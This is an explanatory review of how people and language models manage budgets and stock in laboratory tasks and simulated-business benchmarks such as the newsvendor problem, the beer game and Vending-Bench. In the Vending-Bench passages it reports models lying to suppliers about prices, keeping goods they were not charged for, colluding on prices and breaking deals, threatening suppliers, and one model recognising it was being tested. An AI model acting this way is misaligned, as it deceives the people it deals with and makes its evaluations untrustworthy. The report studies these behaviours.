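Of 13 analyses, nine held up, two found much weaker effects in the same direction, and two failed. One that failed tested the claim that scarcity tires people out. In 2019, the poor did slightly better than the rich on the concentration test. FORRT's *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, an entry in a database of replications, also records that an independent team failed to reproduce the tiring effect in 2018.

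There is therefore good evidence that poor players played carefully and borrowed heavily, but not that the two are linked. If narrowed attention caused the borrowing, the players who concentrated hardest on the current level should have borrowed most, and in the larger sample they didn't. The preview result, which was the most direct evidence that poor players neglected the future, shrank to a difference that chance could easily produce.

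A simpler explanation is that rich and poor players stop at the same good-enough result, such as a nearly clear level. Players with three shots need to borrow constantly to reach it, while players with fifteen seldom do. Shah and colleagues rejected this explanation in 2012 because the poor also took more care over their shots. That shows the two groups played differently, but not that the extra care caused the borrowing. If the simpler explanation is right, a program that ignored its budget when setting its target for each round could overborrow in the same way without feeling any pressure.

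Money worries may themselves also make people think less well, as a 2013 study by Mani and colleagues found. According to Collins's course notes, *Scarcity*, critics argued that the effect appeared only because the analysis split people into "rich" and "poor" instead of using their actual incomes, and the original team recovered it by pooling three experiments. If the effect is real, it depends on human worry, so there is little reason to assume that an AI agent would share it.

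### Late projects and failing ones

Budgets also run out because people underestimate how long work will take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average but took 55.5, and only 30% finished by the date they had predicted. They had also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and their average answer, 49 days, was still too short.

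A similar overrun would ruin the start-up from the previous section, which had $100,000 and monthly bills of $10,000, and put $20,000 into a product that was due to earn after six months. A 64% overrun would delay that income to almost ten months, but the money runs out after eight. A worst-case estimate as optimistic as the students' would have put the delay at 8.6 months, which is long enough to rule out the investment for this company but still more than a month too short. A company with $110,000 that relied on that estimate would have invested and run out of money after nine months. Planners should therefore base a pessimistic payback delay on how long similar projects took, because people's worst-case estimates are too optimistic.

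Buehler and colleagues concluded that people make this error because they imagine the steps of the current project and set aside their experience of earlier ones. In another experiment, the optimism largely disappeared when people had to connect that experience to the new task. The fallacy seems to come mainly from what people attend to, so an AI agent that estimates a completion date from its plan without consulting past records could make the same mistake.

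People may put even more money into a project once it is in trouble, which is called escalation of commitment. Barry Staw demonstrated this in 1976 with 240 business students, who each played a company's financial vice-president. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the rest learned that someone else had made the choice. All then read how the chosen division had performed over the following years, and divided a further $20 million between the two.

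The students who had chosen the division themselves gave it more money when it had done badly (about $13.1 million on average) than when it had done well (about $9.2 million). Those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9.4 million when it had done badly.

Both groups saw the same poor results and differed only in who had made the first decision, which doesn't affect what the next dollar will earn. Giving money to a struggling division can be sensible, since it may need research most, but that reason applied equally to both groups. Staw attributed the extra money to self-justification, people's desire to show that they had been right all along.

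An AI agent has no career or pride to protect in the human sense, but it could still make the same error by relying on its own notes. Anyone who argues for a project in writing and later consults those notes will find many reasons to continue and few to stop. The risk is greater if the agent recorded in its scratchpad why it chose the project but not what results would have justified dropping it.

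### How much cash small firms hold

Nobody can calculate the best plan for a real firm, but bank records show how much cash firms keep. For its 2016 report *Cash is King*, the JPMorgan Chase Institute studied the accounts of 597,000 small American businesses. It measured buffer days, the number of days a firm could pay its usual bills from its balance if all income stopped. The median firm had 27 buffer days, a quarter had fewer than 13, and a quarter had more than 62. Industry medians ranged from 16 days for restaurants to 47 for property businesses.

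Buffer days differ from runway, which counts only the net loss. A restaurant that breaks even has unlimited runway but may still have only 16 buffer days, so a three-week closure could put it out of business. The simulated start-up described at the beginning, with $200,000 and a monthly payroll of $47,000, starts with about 130 buffer days.

A well-managed business can have a small cash buffer. A restaurant with steady daily takings needs less cash than a builder who waits months for payment. Some owners choose to withdraw spare cash, as the profit-seeking owner in Dutta and Radner's model does. Many others would like a larger reserve but don't earn enough to build one. Bank balances alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

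Firms with more cash may survive longer because profitable firms accumulate it, so comparing firms' cash and survival can't show how far cash protects them. To avoid this problem, the economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen used American tax returns in a 1994 study to follow business owners who had received inheritances, since the size of an inheritance has little to do with how well the heir runs a business. An inheritance of $150,000 raised the chance that someone was still running their own business four years later by 1.3 percentage points. Among the businesses that survived, it raised revenue by almost 20%.

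The effect on survival is surprisingly small, but it is an average that includes many owners who were never short of money, so extra cash could do little for them. Some heirs may also have closed healthy businesses because they no longer needed to work, which would make the average understate how much cash protected the others.

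## Short laboratory tasks given to people and to models

Researchers can calculate the best policy for several laboratory tasks besides saving games. They have given these tasks to people for decades, and more recently to language models, so they can check whether people and models make the same errors.

### Ordering stock before demand is known

A newsvendor buys the day's papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and a customer who finds the stall empty buys elsewhere. Choosing how many papers to buy is called the newsvendor problem, and an AI agent that orders sandwiches for a shop faces it every day.

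Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, used a product that sells for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Suppose each unit costs 3 francs. One more unit then earns 9 francs if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above a quarter. The best order is therefore 225, which demand exceeds a quarter of the time. The general rule is

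chance that demand is no higher than the order = cost of too little ÷ (cost of too little + cost of too much)

The ratio here is 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 75%. If the unit costs 9 francs instead, the 9 and the 3 swap places, so the ratio is 25% and the best order is 75 units.

Schweitzer and Cachon had 34 business students place 30 orders each, half at a low unit cost and half at a high one. The students ordered 177 on average at the low cost, when 225 was best, and 134 at the high cost, when 75 was best. Both averages were too close to average demand, which was about 150. Fear of losing money can't explain this, because a cautious buyer would order less than the best amount in both cases. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, or they may dislike ordering either more or less than the actual demand.

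*Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) reports that a replication at two universities found the same pattern. It also cites experiments in which professional purchasing managers made the same error and 100 rounds of practice did not remove it. A newer study, described in Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, concludes instead that experience minimises the error.

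The error reduces profit far more for the product that costs 9 francs than for the one that costs 3. At 3 francs, always ordering 177 gives up less than 5% of the best average profit. At 9 francs, always ordering 134 gives up more than 60%, and ordering average demand earns no profit on average.

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the same problem to three older models, with 15 rounds at each cost and ten repetitions:

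| | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| Students (2000) | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

The table suggests that the models made a different error from the students, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a stronger form of the human bias. The students responded too weakly to the cost, ordering 43 more units of the cheap product than of the expensive one when they should have ordered 150 more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered only 7 more, and LLaMA-8B ordered fewer. At a cost of 9 francs a unit, an agent that always ordered 175 units would lose about 89 francs a round on average, while the best order would earn about 113. The models often cited "balance" in their written reasoning, and some calculated the right order and then ordered a different amount.

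Other models differ widely. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five on a high-profit product and scored them on a scale where 0 means the best order and 1 means average demand. The students in the 2000 study would score about 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias towards average demand, GPT-4.1 scored 0.4 and GPT-4o scored about 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.4, which means it ordered less than average demand when the best order was above it. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 0.7 to about 0.26 when the prompt told it to reason more slowly.

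The two teams also disagree about whether models chase demand, meaning that they move each order towards the previous round's demand, which carries no information about the next round. Liu and colleagues found that models do this far more than people, while Zhao and colleagues found that they do it less. In Liu's study, after the rounds where its order missed demand by the most, GPT-4o moved towards the last demand at least 83% of the time, while people usually left their orders unchanged. The results may conflict partly because Liu and colleagues counted the direction of each change, while Zhao and colleagues used the correlation between an order and the previous demand. A model that always moved its order 1% of the way towards the last demand would count as chasing in every round on Liu's measure, but its correlation on Zhao's would be only about 0.14.

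Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,320 cases in which unsold stock carries over to the next period. They varied the profit per sale relative to the cost of storage, so that the target chance of having enough stock ranged from 50% to 95%. A standard ordering formula had stock left over in 47% of periods at the lowest target and 60% at the highest, while Gemini had stock left over in 74% and 76%. Delivery delays stop any method from matching the targets exactly, but Gemini hardly adjusted to the change in target. An agent like this therefore ties up about as much cash in stock when storage is expensive as when it is cheap.

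Gemini still earned more than the formula overall, 49% of an ideal profit compared with 45%. All of its advantage came from the one-third of cases in which delivery times were random and a quarter of orders never arrived. In those cases, the formula counted the lost goods as still on their way and earned 15%, while Gemini often identified them as missing and earned 35%.

Baek and colleagues also had 69 students play three of the cases. With the formula's advice, the students earned 47% of the ideal profit, about the same as the model with the same advice (48%). Students who saw both the formula's advice and the model's reasoning earned 53%, partly because they stepped in when the model failed to detect a lost order.

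### Orders already on the way

The beer game adds a delay between paying for goods and receiving them. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each orders from the next up the chain. Goods take at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes a customer costs $1. Only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a study he published in final form in 1989, analysed eleven games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. He compared them with a simple rule:

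order = expected weekly demand + target − stock in hand − goods on order

The target covers both stock on hand and goods on order. Customer demand rose from four cases a week to eight and then stayed constant. Yet the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and the teams' costs were ten times those of the rule. This growth in swings along the chain is called the bullwhip effect.

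Players behaved as if they counted only 34% of the goods on order. Suppose a player needs 12 extra cases and counts a third of what is on the way. The player orders 12 in the first week, 8 in the second and about 5 in the third, all before the first delivery. The total is about 25 cases, more than twice what was needed, and storing the surplus costs $0.50 a week. One factory player ignored goods on order and ended up with 69 cases.

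Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When asked to sketch customer demand, they usually drew a large rise followed by a fall, which was the pattern their own orders had created. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) recounts that Croson and Donohue later told players how demand was distributed. The swings remained, so better forecasts would not have prevented them.

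All five language models that Zhao and colleagues tested made the same error and amplified the swings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had shown no bias in the newsvendor problem, was the worst, with orders at one level varying 19 to 29 times as much as at the level below. Doing well on a single order is therefore weak evidence that an agent can keep track of a series of them.

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much better on average. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models had roughly twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of the small open model Qwen3 4B were 77% lower. Much stronger models have appeared since.

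Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's mean cost was 3,927, but its worst was 8,644, more than the average student team's. The variation between games grew over time and further up the supply chain, as small early differences altered later stocks and backlogs. *MANGO Arena* (2026), another supply-chain test, reports that results varied enough between runs to reverse conclusions about which model is better.

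Long and colleagues then had Qwen3 take the most common of 100 answers for each order, which should remove occasional slips, but the runs varied about as much as before. They concluded that the models have no stable ordering rule and tend to overreact to backlogs or neglect goods on order. Telling the agents how much was on order helped little and often made the swings worse, so missing information was not the main problem.

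Giving each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed worked better. Costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and by 41% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. An agent that had run out of stock could no longer respond by ordering far too much.

### Trying something new while turns remain

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. Trying an unfamiliar option uses a turn that could have gone to a reliable option. A company faces the same trade-off when it tests a new advertising channel.

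Like the investments described earlier, trying a new option is worthwhile only if enough turns remain to make up for the expected loss on the first try. Suppose a familiar option always yields 50, and a new one yields either 10 every time or 60 every time, with equal chances. The new option yields 35 on average, so the first try loses an average of 15 compared with the familiar option. Half the time, the player finds that the new option is better and gains 10 on every later turn, which averages out to a gain of 5 per later turn. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if more than four turns are left, counting the trial itself. A sensible player tries new options early and stops as the end approaches.

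*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two such games. In the first, 45 people played ten-round games with two options whose average payouts stayed fixed. In the second, 31 people chose among four options for 300 rounds, and the average payouts drifted. An option that started at 80 was expected to fall to about 65 within 42 rounds, so a player who settled on it early had to keep checking the others.

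People explored partly at random and partly by choosing the options they knew least about. Models did less of this directed exploration than people, but did more when Zhang and colleagues switched on their reasoning. In the two-option game, reasoning models explored about as people did. In the drifting game, people adapted better and lost the least reward, although some reasoning models came close.

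Models also did a larger share of their exploring early than people did. This is the right order when payouts never change, but if payouts drift, the model ends up relying on old information, like a company that tests its advertising channels in January and sticks with one all year.

### Sharing a resource that can collapse

Several agents may also share one budget, as a company's departments do. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this with a shared resource such as a lake of fish. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that five copies of a model each decide privately how much to take every month. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the lake holds up to 100 units, the remaining stock doubles after each harvest, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5. The game lasts at most 12 rounds.

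The group can take half the lake each round without shrinking it. If each of the five agents takes 10 units, the lake returns to 100 every time, and they harvest 600 over 12 rounds. If each takes 11, the lake starts the second round at 90, the third at 70 and the fourth at 30, which is less than they want to take. They empty it in that round and end with 195. A small excess is enough to ruin them because each round's shortfall reduces the next round's growth. (If only the harvest counts, they should take everything in the last round, for a total of 650.)

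People also overuse shared resources. In laboratory games that Elinor Ostrom and colleagues ran in the early 1990s, groups harvested too much when they could not talk and did much better when they could. Those games had different rules from GovSim, so we can't tell from them whether people would beat the models at it.

Few of the models in the original GovSim tests sustained the shared resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failed because they could not reason about the long-term effects of what they took. GovSim can include a line in the prompt telling an agent what would happen if everyone took the same amount. *Theory of Scene* leaves this line out because the test is meant to show whether the agent reaches that conclusion on its own.

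Agents don't always act on the consequences they work out. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, write rules as short programs and vote on them. In the harshest version, fishing alone can't support all five. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including rules that removed members, but then voted against adopting those rules. Longer reasoning and starting with a reserve each partly fixed this.

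Reasoning can also make cooperation worse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a 2025 experiment in which players could pay to punish anyone who did not contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models more often declined to pay for punishment and relied on the others' contributions, which left both the group and its members with less. Each of these models may have calculated its own immediate interest correctly, in which case better arithmetic would not have helped the group.

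### Spreading money over several periods

Fewer experiments have tested models on saving problems than have tested people. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares a language model's advice on saving over a lifetime with the plan from a standard economic model. In the economic plan, a person who loses their job barely cuts spending, because they draw on savings built up for that purpose. The language model's recommended spending rose and fell closely with income. It also advised retired people to draw down their savings more slowly than the economic plan did.

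Players in the saving games also let past income influence their spending, but they mostly saved too little at first, while this advice tends too much towards leaving savings untouched. A company that followed it would cut useful spending as soon as sales dipped, even if it had enough savings to cover the shortfall.

*STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, found that models often solved an easier saving problem than the one they were given. In 36% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated two years of future income as if it would all arrive after one year. At 10% interest, $100 in each of the next two years is worth about $174 today, but this shortcut gives $182, so the saver would plan to spend money they don't have. Many other wrong answers used a simpler textbook equation that left out the saver's dislike of risk.

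### Whether these tasks measure memory

Business courses have taught the newsvendor problem and the beer game for decades, so models have probably read the questions, the solutions and accounts of how people go wrong. Liu and colleagues even kept the name of Schweitzer and Cachon's invented product, the "wodget". A model could therefore score well by recalling the answer, or badly by imitating the people it has read about. Neither fully explains Liu and colleagues' results, because the models missed the published answer and responded to cost much less than people did.

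Researchers can check whether models are recalling known answers by changing the numbers. Liu and colleagues moved demand to between 901 and 1,200, which makes the best order 1,125 or 975, depending on the cost, and supplied the formula. GPT-4o then missed by about one unit and GPT-4 by 13 and 5, while LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,001 whatever the cost. The two larger models could evidently do the arithmetic, so their earlier failure probably lay in not applying the right rule. The test can't settle this because it changed the demand range as well as supplying the formula, but the new range gives no hint about which rule to use. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias is built into the models' design because it survives when the models are given the formula, but GPT-4o's tiny errors here are weak support for that.

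Baek and colleagues generated 720 cases with new demand patterns, so a model could not have memorised the right orders. When delivery times were predictable and demand rose steadily, Gemini 3 Flash earned 75% of the ideal profit, compared with 63% for the formula. When demand fluctuated around a constant average, it earned 65%, compared with 80% for the formula, partly because it mistook random variation for trends. An agent with the same weakness could spend its reserve on extra stock after a few weeks of high sales that were due to chance.

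The other 600 cases used real sales from the clothing chain H&M, with product descriptions and dates. General knowledge helped here because Gemini could expect swimwear to sell in summer. With predictable deliveries, the two earned 54% of the ideal profit when Gemini supplied the forecast and the formula chose the order, compared with 49% for either alone.

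## Simulated shops, where money comes back within days

Most laboratory tasks test one kind of decision at a time, but an agent running a simulated shop has to order goods, set prices, restock and pay bills for months, and every mistake reduces the same bank balance. These shops are still a fairly easy test of managing money over long periods, because an agent that buys drinks on Monday can often earn the money back within a week or two.

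### The first vending machine

Backlund and Petersson published Vending-Bench in February 2025, and the models they tested are now long out of date. Each model ran a simulated vending machine five times, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day, until it used up 2,000 messages or went bankrupt. The one human player completed 67 days.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
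|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the human on average, but two of its five runs made no profit, and in the worst one it sold nothing. The human played only once, so their consistency is harder to judge.

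Sonnet also managed its cash poorly when business was good. In its most profitable run, it ordered new goods whenever the machine ran low instead of first using the stock in its storeroom. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the opening $500 in cash. Most of the profit was held as unsold stock, which the scoring valued at cost.

### Breakdowns with money in the bank

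The failed runs usually began when the agent misjudged the timing of a delivery. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date, and the agent assumed the goods would be there that morning, although they might arrive later in the day. Its attempt to restock the machine then failed. Many agents treated this error as a crisis, where a person would have waited or checked again.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also believed that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It announced that the business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the $2 daily fee, and reported this to the FBI as theft. It still had $476, enough for 238 days of fees. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half of its opening balance left. Claude 3.5 Haiku did eventually run short of money,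 after it checked its stock once, too early, and then spent weeks threatening the supplier with legal action while the daily fee drained its account.

In these runs, the agents broke down before they ran short of money. They failed at the first step of managing a shrinking budget, knowing how much is left, although they could check the balance with a single tool call.

A full context window is a more plausible cause. Of the nine models Backlund and Petersson compared, seven stopped selling, on average, after their windows had filled, five of them within 15 days. Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of 0.167 between the average day sales stopped and the average day the window filled, and concluded that growing input length could not by itself explain the decline. But that correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its window filled on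 day 111. Without it, the correlation is 0.81.

Text lost from the context window may therefore have contributed more than the published correlation suggests. It can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku typically stopped selling on day 8, when its window still held everything from the start of the run, and a larger window made GPT-4o mini's results worse.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting balance and daily fee, using GPT-4o mini. With $100 instead of $500, the agent sold much less, and with $2,500 it sold only slightly more. When they raised the fee to $5 a day, every run ended before day 100, when $500 would have run out with no sales or purchases. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent often waited for the next day. They suggest that a regular bill pushes an agent to act, but the evidence is limited because they tested one weak model with five runs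 per setting.

### Vending-Bench 2

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2. According to the company's page on the new test, the agent again starts with $500 but now has a full simulated year. It searches the web for wholesalers, bargains with them by email and pays for goods, which arrive at a storeroom. It then moves them to the vending machine and sets prices. Card payments reach its account within a day, while coins and notes stay in the machine until the agent collects them.

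Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal after the agent has agreed to it, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 fee for more than ten days in a row. Only the final bank balance counts, so an agent can no longer score well by filling its storeroom, as Sonnet did.

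The results below come from the leaderboard of 23 September 2026 and from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which Andon Labs published a day later. Each is an average of five or six runs, and they include two low scores for comparison.

| Model | Average final balance | Profit per day over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
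| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | $13 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | −$1 |

The best models tend to stay as active late in the year as at the start, and they find goods at low prices. The balances don't include the cost of running the agent, which was $810 for a year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

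Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, placed 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a mid-November article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. On September's scores, 12th place required at least about $7,500. The agent realised that it was in a test and recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices.

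### How little the agent has to fear

The agent is rarely in danger of running out of money, so that risk rarely justifies small orders. With no sales and no purchases, $500 covers the fee for 250 days, and the ten-day grace period keeps the business open until about day 260. The fee comes to $730 over the year, so the agent needs only $230 of profit on its goods to survive.

A working vending machine quickly earns enough to cover its $2 daily fee. The human player in the original test gained $344 in 67 days after paying $134 in fees. Before fees, that is about $7 a day, or $1.39 for each item sold, so two sales a day more than cover the fee. GPT-6 Astra's profit in Vending-Bench 2 averaged $41 a day, enough to pay the fee for another twenty days.

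Delivery delays don't change this much. An agent that spends $400 on its first order can still cover 50 days of fees while it waits a few days for the goods. The larger danger is that a dishonest supplier takes the $400 and leaves the agent with $100 for another attempt. Grok 4.3's average of $35 shows that an agent can still lose nearly everything. But a competent agent's final balance mainly reflects how cheaply it buys and how steadily it keeps working, and is weak evidence of how it would manage a short runway.

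The best balances may also be far below what is possible. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's result. That would take a profit of about $171 a day, while the one person who played the original version made about $5 a day after fees. Because the $63,000 is an estimate and not a person's actual result, it is better evidence of how much room the simulation leaves for improvement than for Epoch AI's conclusion that top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance.

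### Suppliers who can be talked round

Low purchase prices are less impressive if the supplier gives in too easily. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a rival test from Alibaba, criticizes Vending-Bench for using language models to play the suppliers. Such a supplier may quote different prices from one run to the next, and a persuasive agent can talk it into selling below its own minimum price.

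Andon Labs' logs partly support the objection. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. It also once multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. These actions raised both models' balances. A real wholesaler might also match a false quote, but it could ask to see an invoice.

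Hard bargaining and dishonest suppliers make empty promises less rewarding in Vending-Bench 2, but its suppliers have no fixed minimum price. There are better reasons to think the leading scores reflect some skill. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money, never lied. Fan and colleagues' results also support this, because in their test a fixed program decides every price and a language model only puts the decision into words. Claude Opus 4.7 got the best prices of their 18 models, closing on average 81% of the gap between the market price and the supplier's minimum. Of the five models they tested that were in Vending-Bench 2's top ten in September, it also ranked highest on that benchmark. Its low prices there were probably not just due to gullible suppliers.

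However, ranking those five models by final money gives a completely different order in each test. GPT-5.5 came second among them in E-Commerce Bench and last in Vending-Bench 2. The tests differ in many ways besides their suppliers, so this doesn't show which ranking is more accurate, but neither reliably predicts the other.

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing machines at the same location, which lowers their income. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 there, compared with $14,428 when it ran a machine alone. Agents can try to avoid a price war by agreeing on prices, and Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined such agreements in all six of its games. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Because Arena balances depend partly on what rivals do, they are a poor measure of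 how well an agent manages its own budget.

### Paying before the goods arrive

*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the vending task as open software. The agent can take four actions a day, such as researching products, ordering stock and setting prices. It pays for each order in advance and receives the goods after a fixed delay. The score on the last day counts cash, stock at its wholesale price and orders still on the way.

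Gemini 3 Pro averaged 11,272 over five runs of a simulated year, about twice as much as Gemini 3 Flash and more than ten times as much as GPT-5.2. These models date from around the end of 2025. Pro used its daily actions to explore the market, while Flash often waited. Waiting costs nothing on the day, but the agent permanently loses the chance to find a better product.

A larger product range did not always improve agents' results. Hu and colleagues expanded the range in three steps, which raised the profit a good agent could make. Flash's result rose from 3,512 to 5,676, but Pro's fell from 14,090 to 11,272. An agent that can manage a small range profitably may still divide its money badly across a larger one.

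### Paying for stock only after a sale

An online shop can avoid buying stock in advance by ordering each item from a supplier once a customer has bought it. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of this business with data on almost 99,000 real products. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan security deposit and space for 50 products. It pays the supplier as soon as a customer buys something, but receives the customer's payment only after delivery and a further delay. Fines that the agent can't pay come out of the deposit, and the shop closes when the deposit is gone.

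The agent holds no stock, so it can't be left with unsold goods, but it must pay for each item before the money from the sale arrives. Suppose every item costs 50 yuan and sells for 85, and the money takes 20 days to arrive. The opening 2,000 yuan can pay for 40 items every 20 days, or two a day. The agent can't fill a third daily order, however profitable it would be. Once the money from those 40 sales arrives, the agent has 3,400 yuan, enough for more than three orders a day. The shop should grow quickly if the agent keeps reinvesting.

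The three human players, who had never run an online shop, did this far better than the agents. Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two harnesses, a minimal one called ReAct and one called Hermes that adds memory, planning and code. They ran each combination three times, for 48 runs in all.

| | Average final assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35% |
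| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51% |
| Simple rule | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ReAct | 6,560 | 450 | 42% |

The best combination reached 27.3% of the human average. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means little because its three runs varied widely. The simple rule, which removes troubled products each day and fills the empty spaces from a market report, beat six of the 16 combinations.

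Every combination ended with more than its opening 3,000 yuan on average, so the agents' main problem was slow growth. People accepted a lower margin than the agents and handled several times as many orders. As they grew richer, they also moved to more expensive products, which cost them about 43 to 53 yuan each on average in the first three months and about 59 to 91 in the last three. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed in much the same price range all year, as if they were still short of cash.

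Many agents also did less and less. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of one run that its shop could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 47 products to three in one run because it wrongly believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. Qwen3.7-Max once stopped filling empty spaces on day 282 because it misremembered day 285 as the end, when it had 83 days left.

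Inactivity does not explain the whole gap. With the minimal harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made 7,257 tool calls, compared with 8,311 for the humans, but ended with less than a fifth of their assets.

### Profitable sales and an empty bank account

E-Commerce Bench puts the agent under more pressure, because the agent must buy stock in advance and then wait for the money from its sales. It starts with 100,000 yuan and can run up to four online shops for a year. When it ships an order, the platform holds the payment for nine days and then moves it to an online wallet. The agent must withdraw the money from the wallet before it can pay a bill. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the agent pays 2,447 yuan for 40 items of stock on the first day and receives the first cash from them on day 16. The run ends if the bank balance is negative for ten consecutive days.

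Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed in two of their five runs, and Qwen3.5-Plus failed in four. Two of GPT-5.5's runs ended on day 17, so the agent must have overdrawn its account by about day 8. No agent had money in its wallet before day 15.

The earlier formula for the largest safe investment shows that this was easily avoidable. Opening four shops costs 2,000 yuan. The most expensive kind costs 130 yuan a day to run, so running four for 16 days costs about 8,300 yuan. An agent could therefore keep back a little over 10,000 yuan, plus some for shipping and storage, and spend almost 90% of its opening cash on stock.

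Some agents left their bank account overdrawn when their wallet held enough to cover the shortfall. Across the 90 runs, this happened on 66 of the 177 mornings when an account was overdrawn. The software reminds an agent when its balance won't cover the day's running costs, but it doesn't count the overdrawn days. These agents didn't transfer the money, although they had been warned and the transfer was free.

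Fan and colleagues conclude that a large cash buffer helps an agent survive but limits its growth. Three models kept more than 15,000 yuan in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Of the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned most held the smallest buffers on average. But this comparison excludes the models that failed, so it makes thin buffers look safer than they were. It also can't separate the effect of the buffer from the skill of the model, since a model that buys well can profitably spend more of its cash.

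The average score also doesn't show how risky a model is. GPT-5.5 came third, with a mean of 702,000 yuan, although it went bankrupt in two of its five runs. If those two runs ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about 1.17 million. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.43 million with no bankruptcies, so its results give no reason to think high returns required that much risk.

### Credit, and stock that goes stale

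A business can also pay its suppliers later. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an agent. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 days, starting with $7,000. Buyers and sellers can agree on payment terms of up to 90 days, with 30 as the default. Unsold green beans become worthless after 60 days, and roasted coffee after 21. A firm goes bankrupt as soon as its cash falls below zero.

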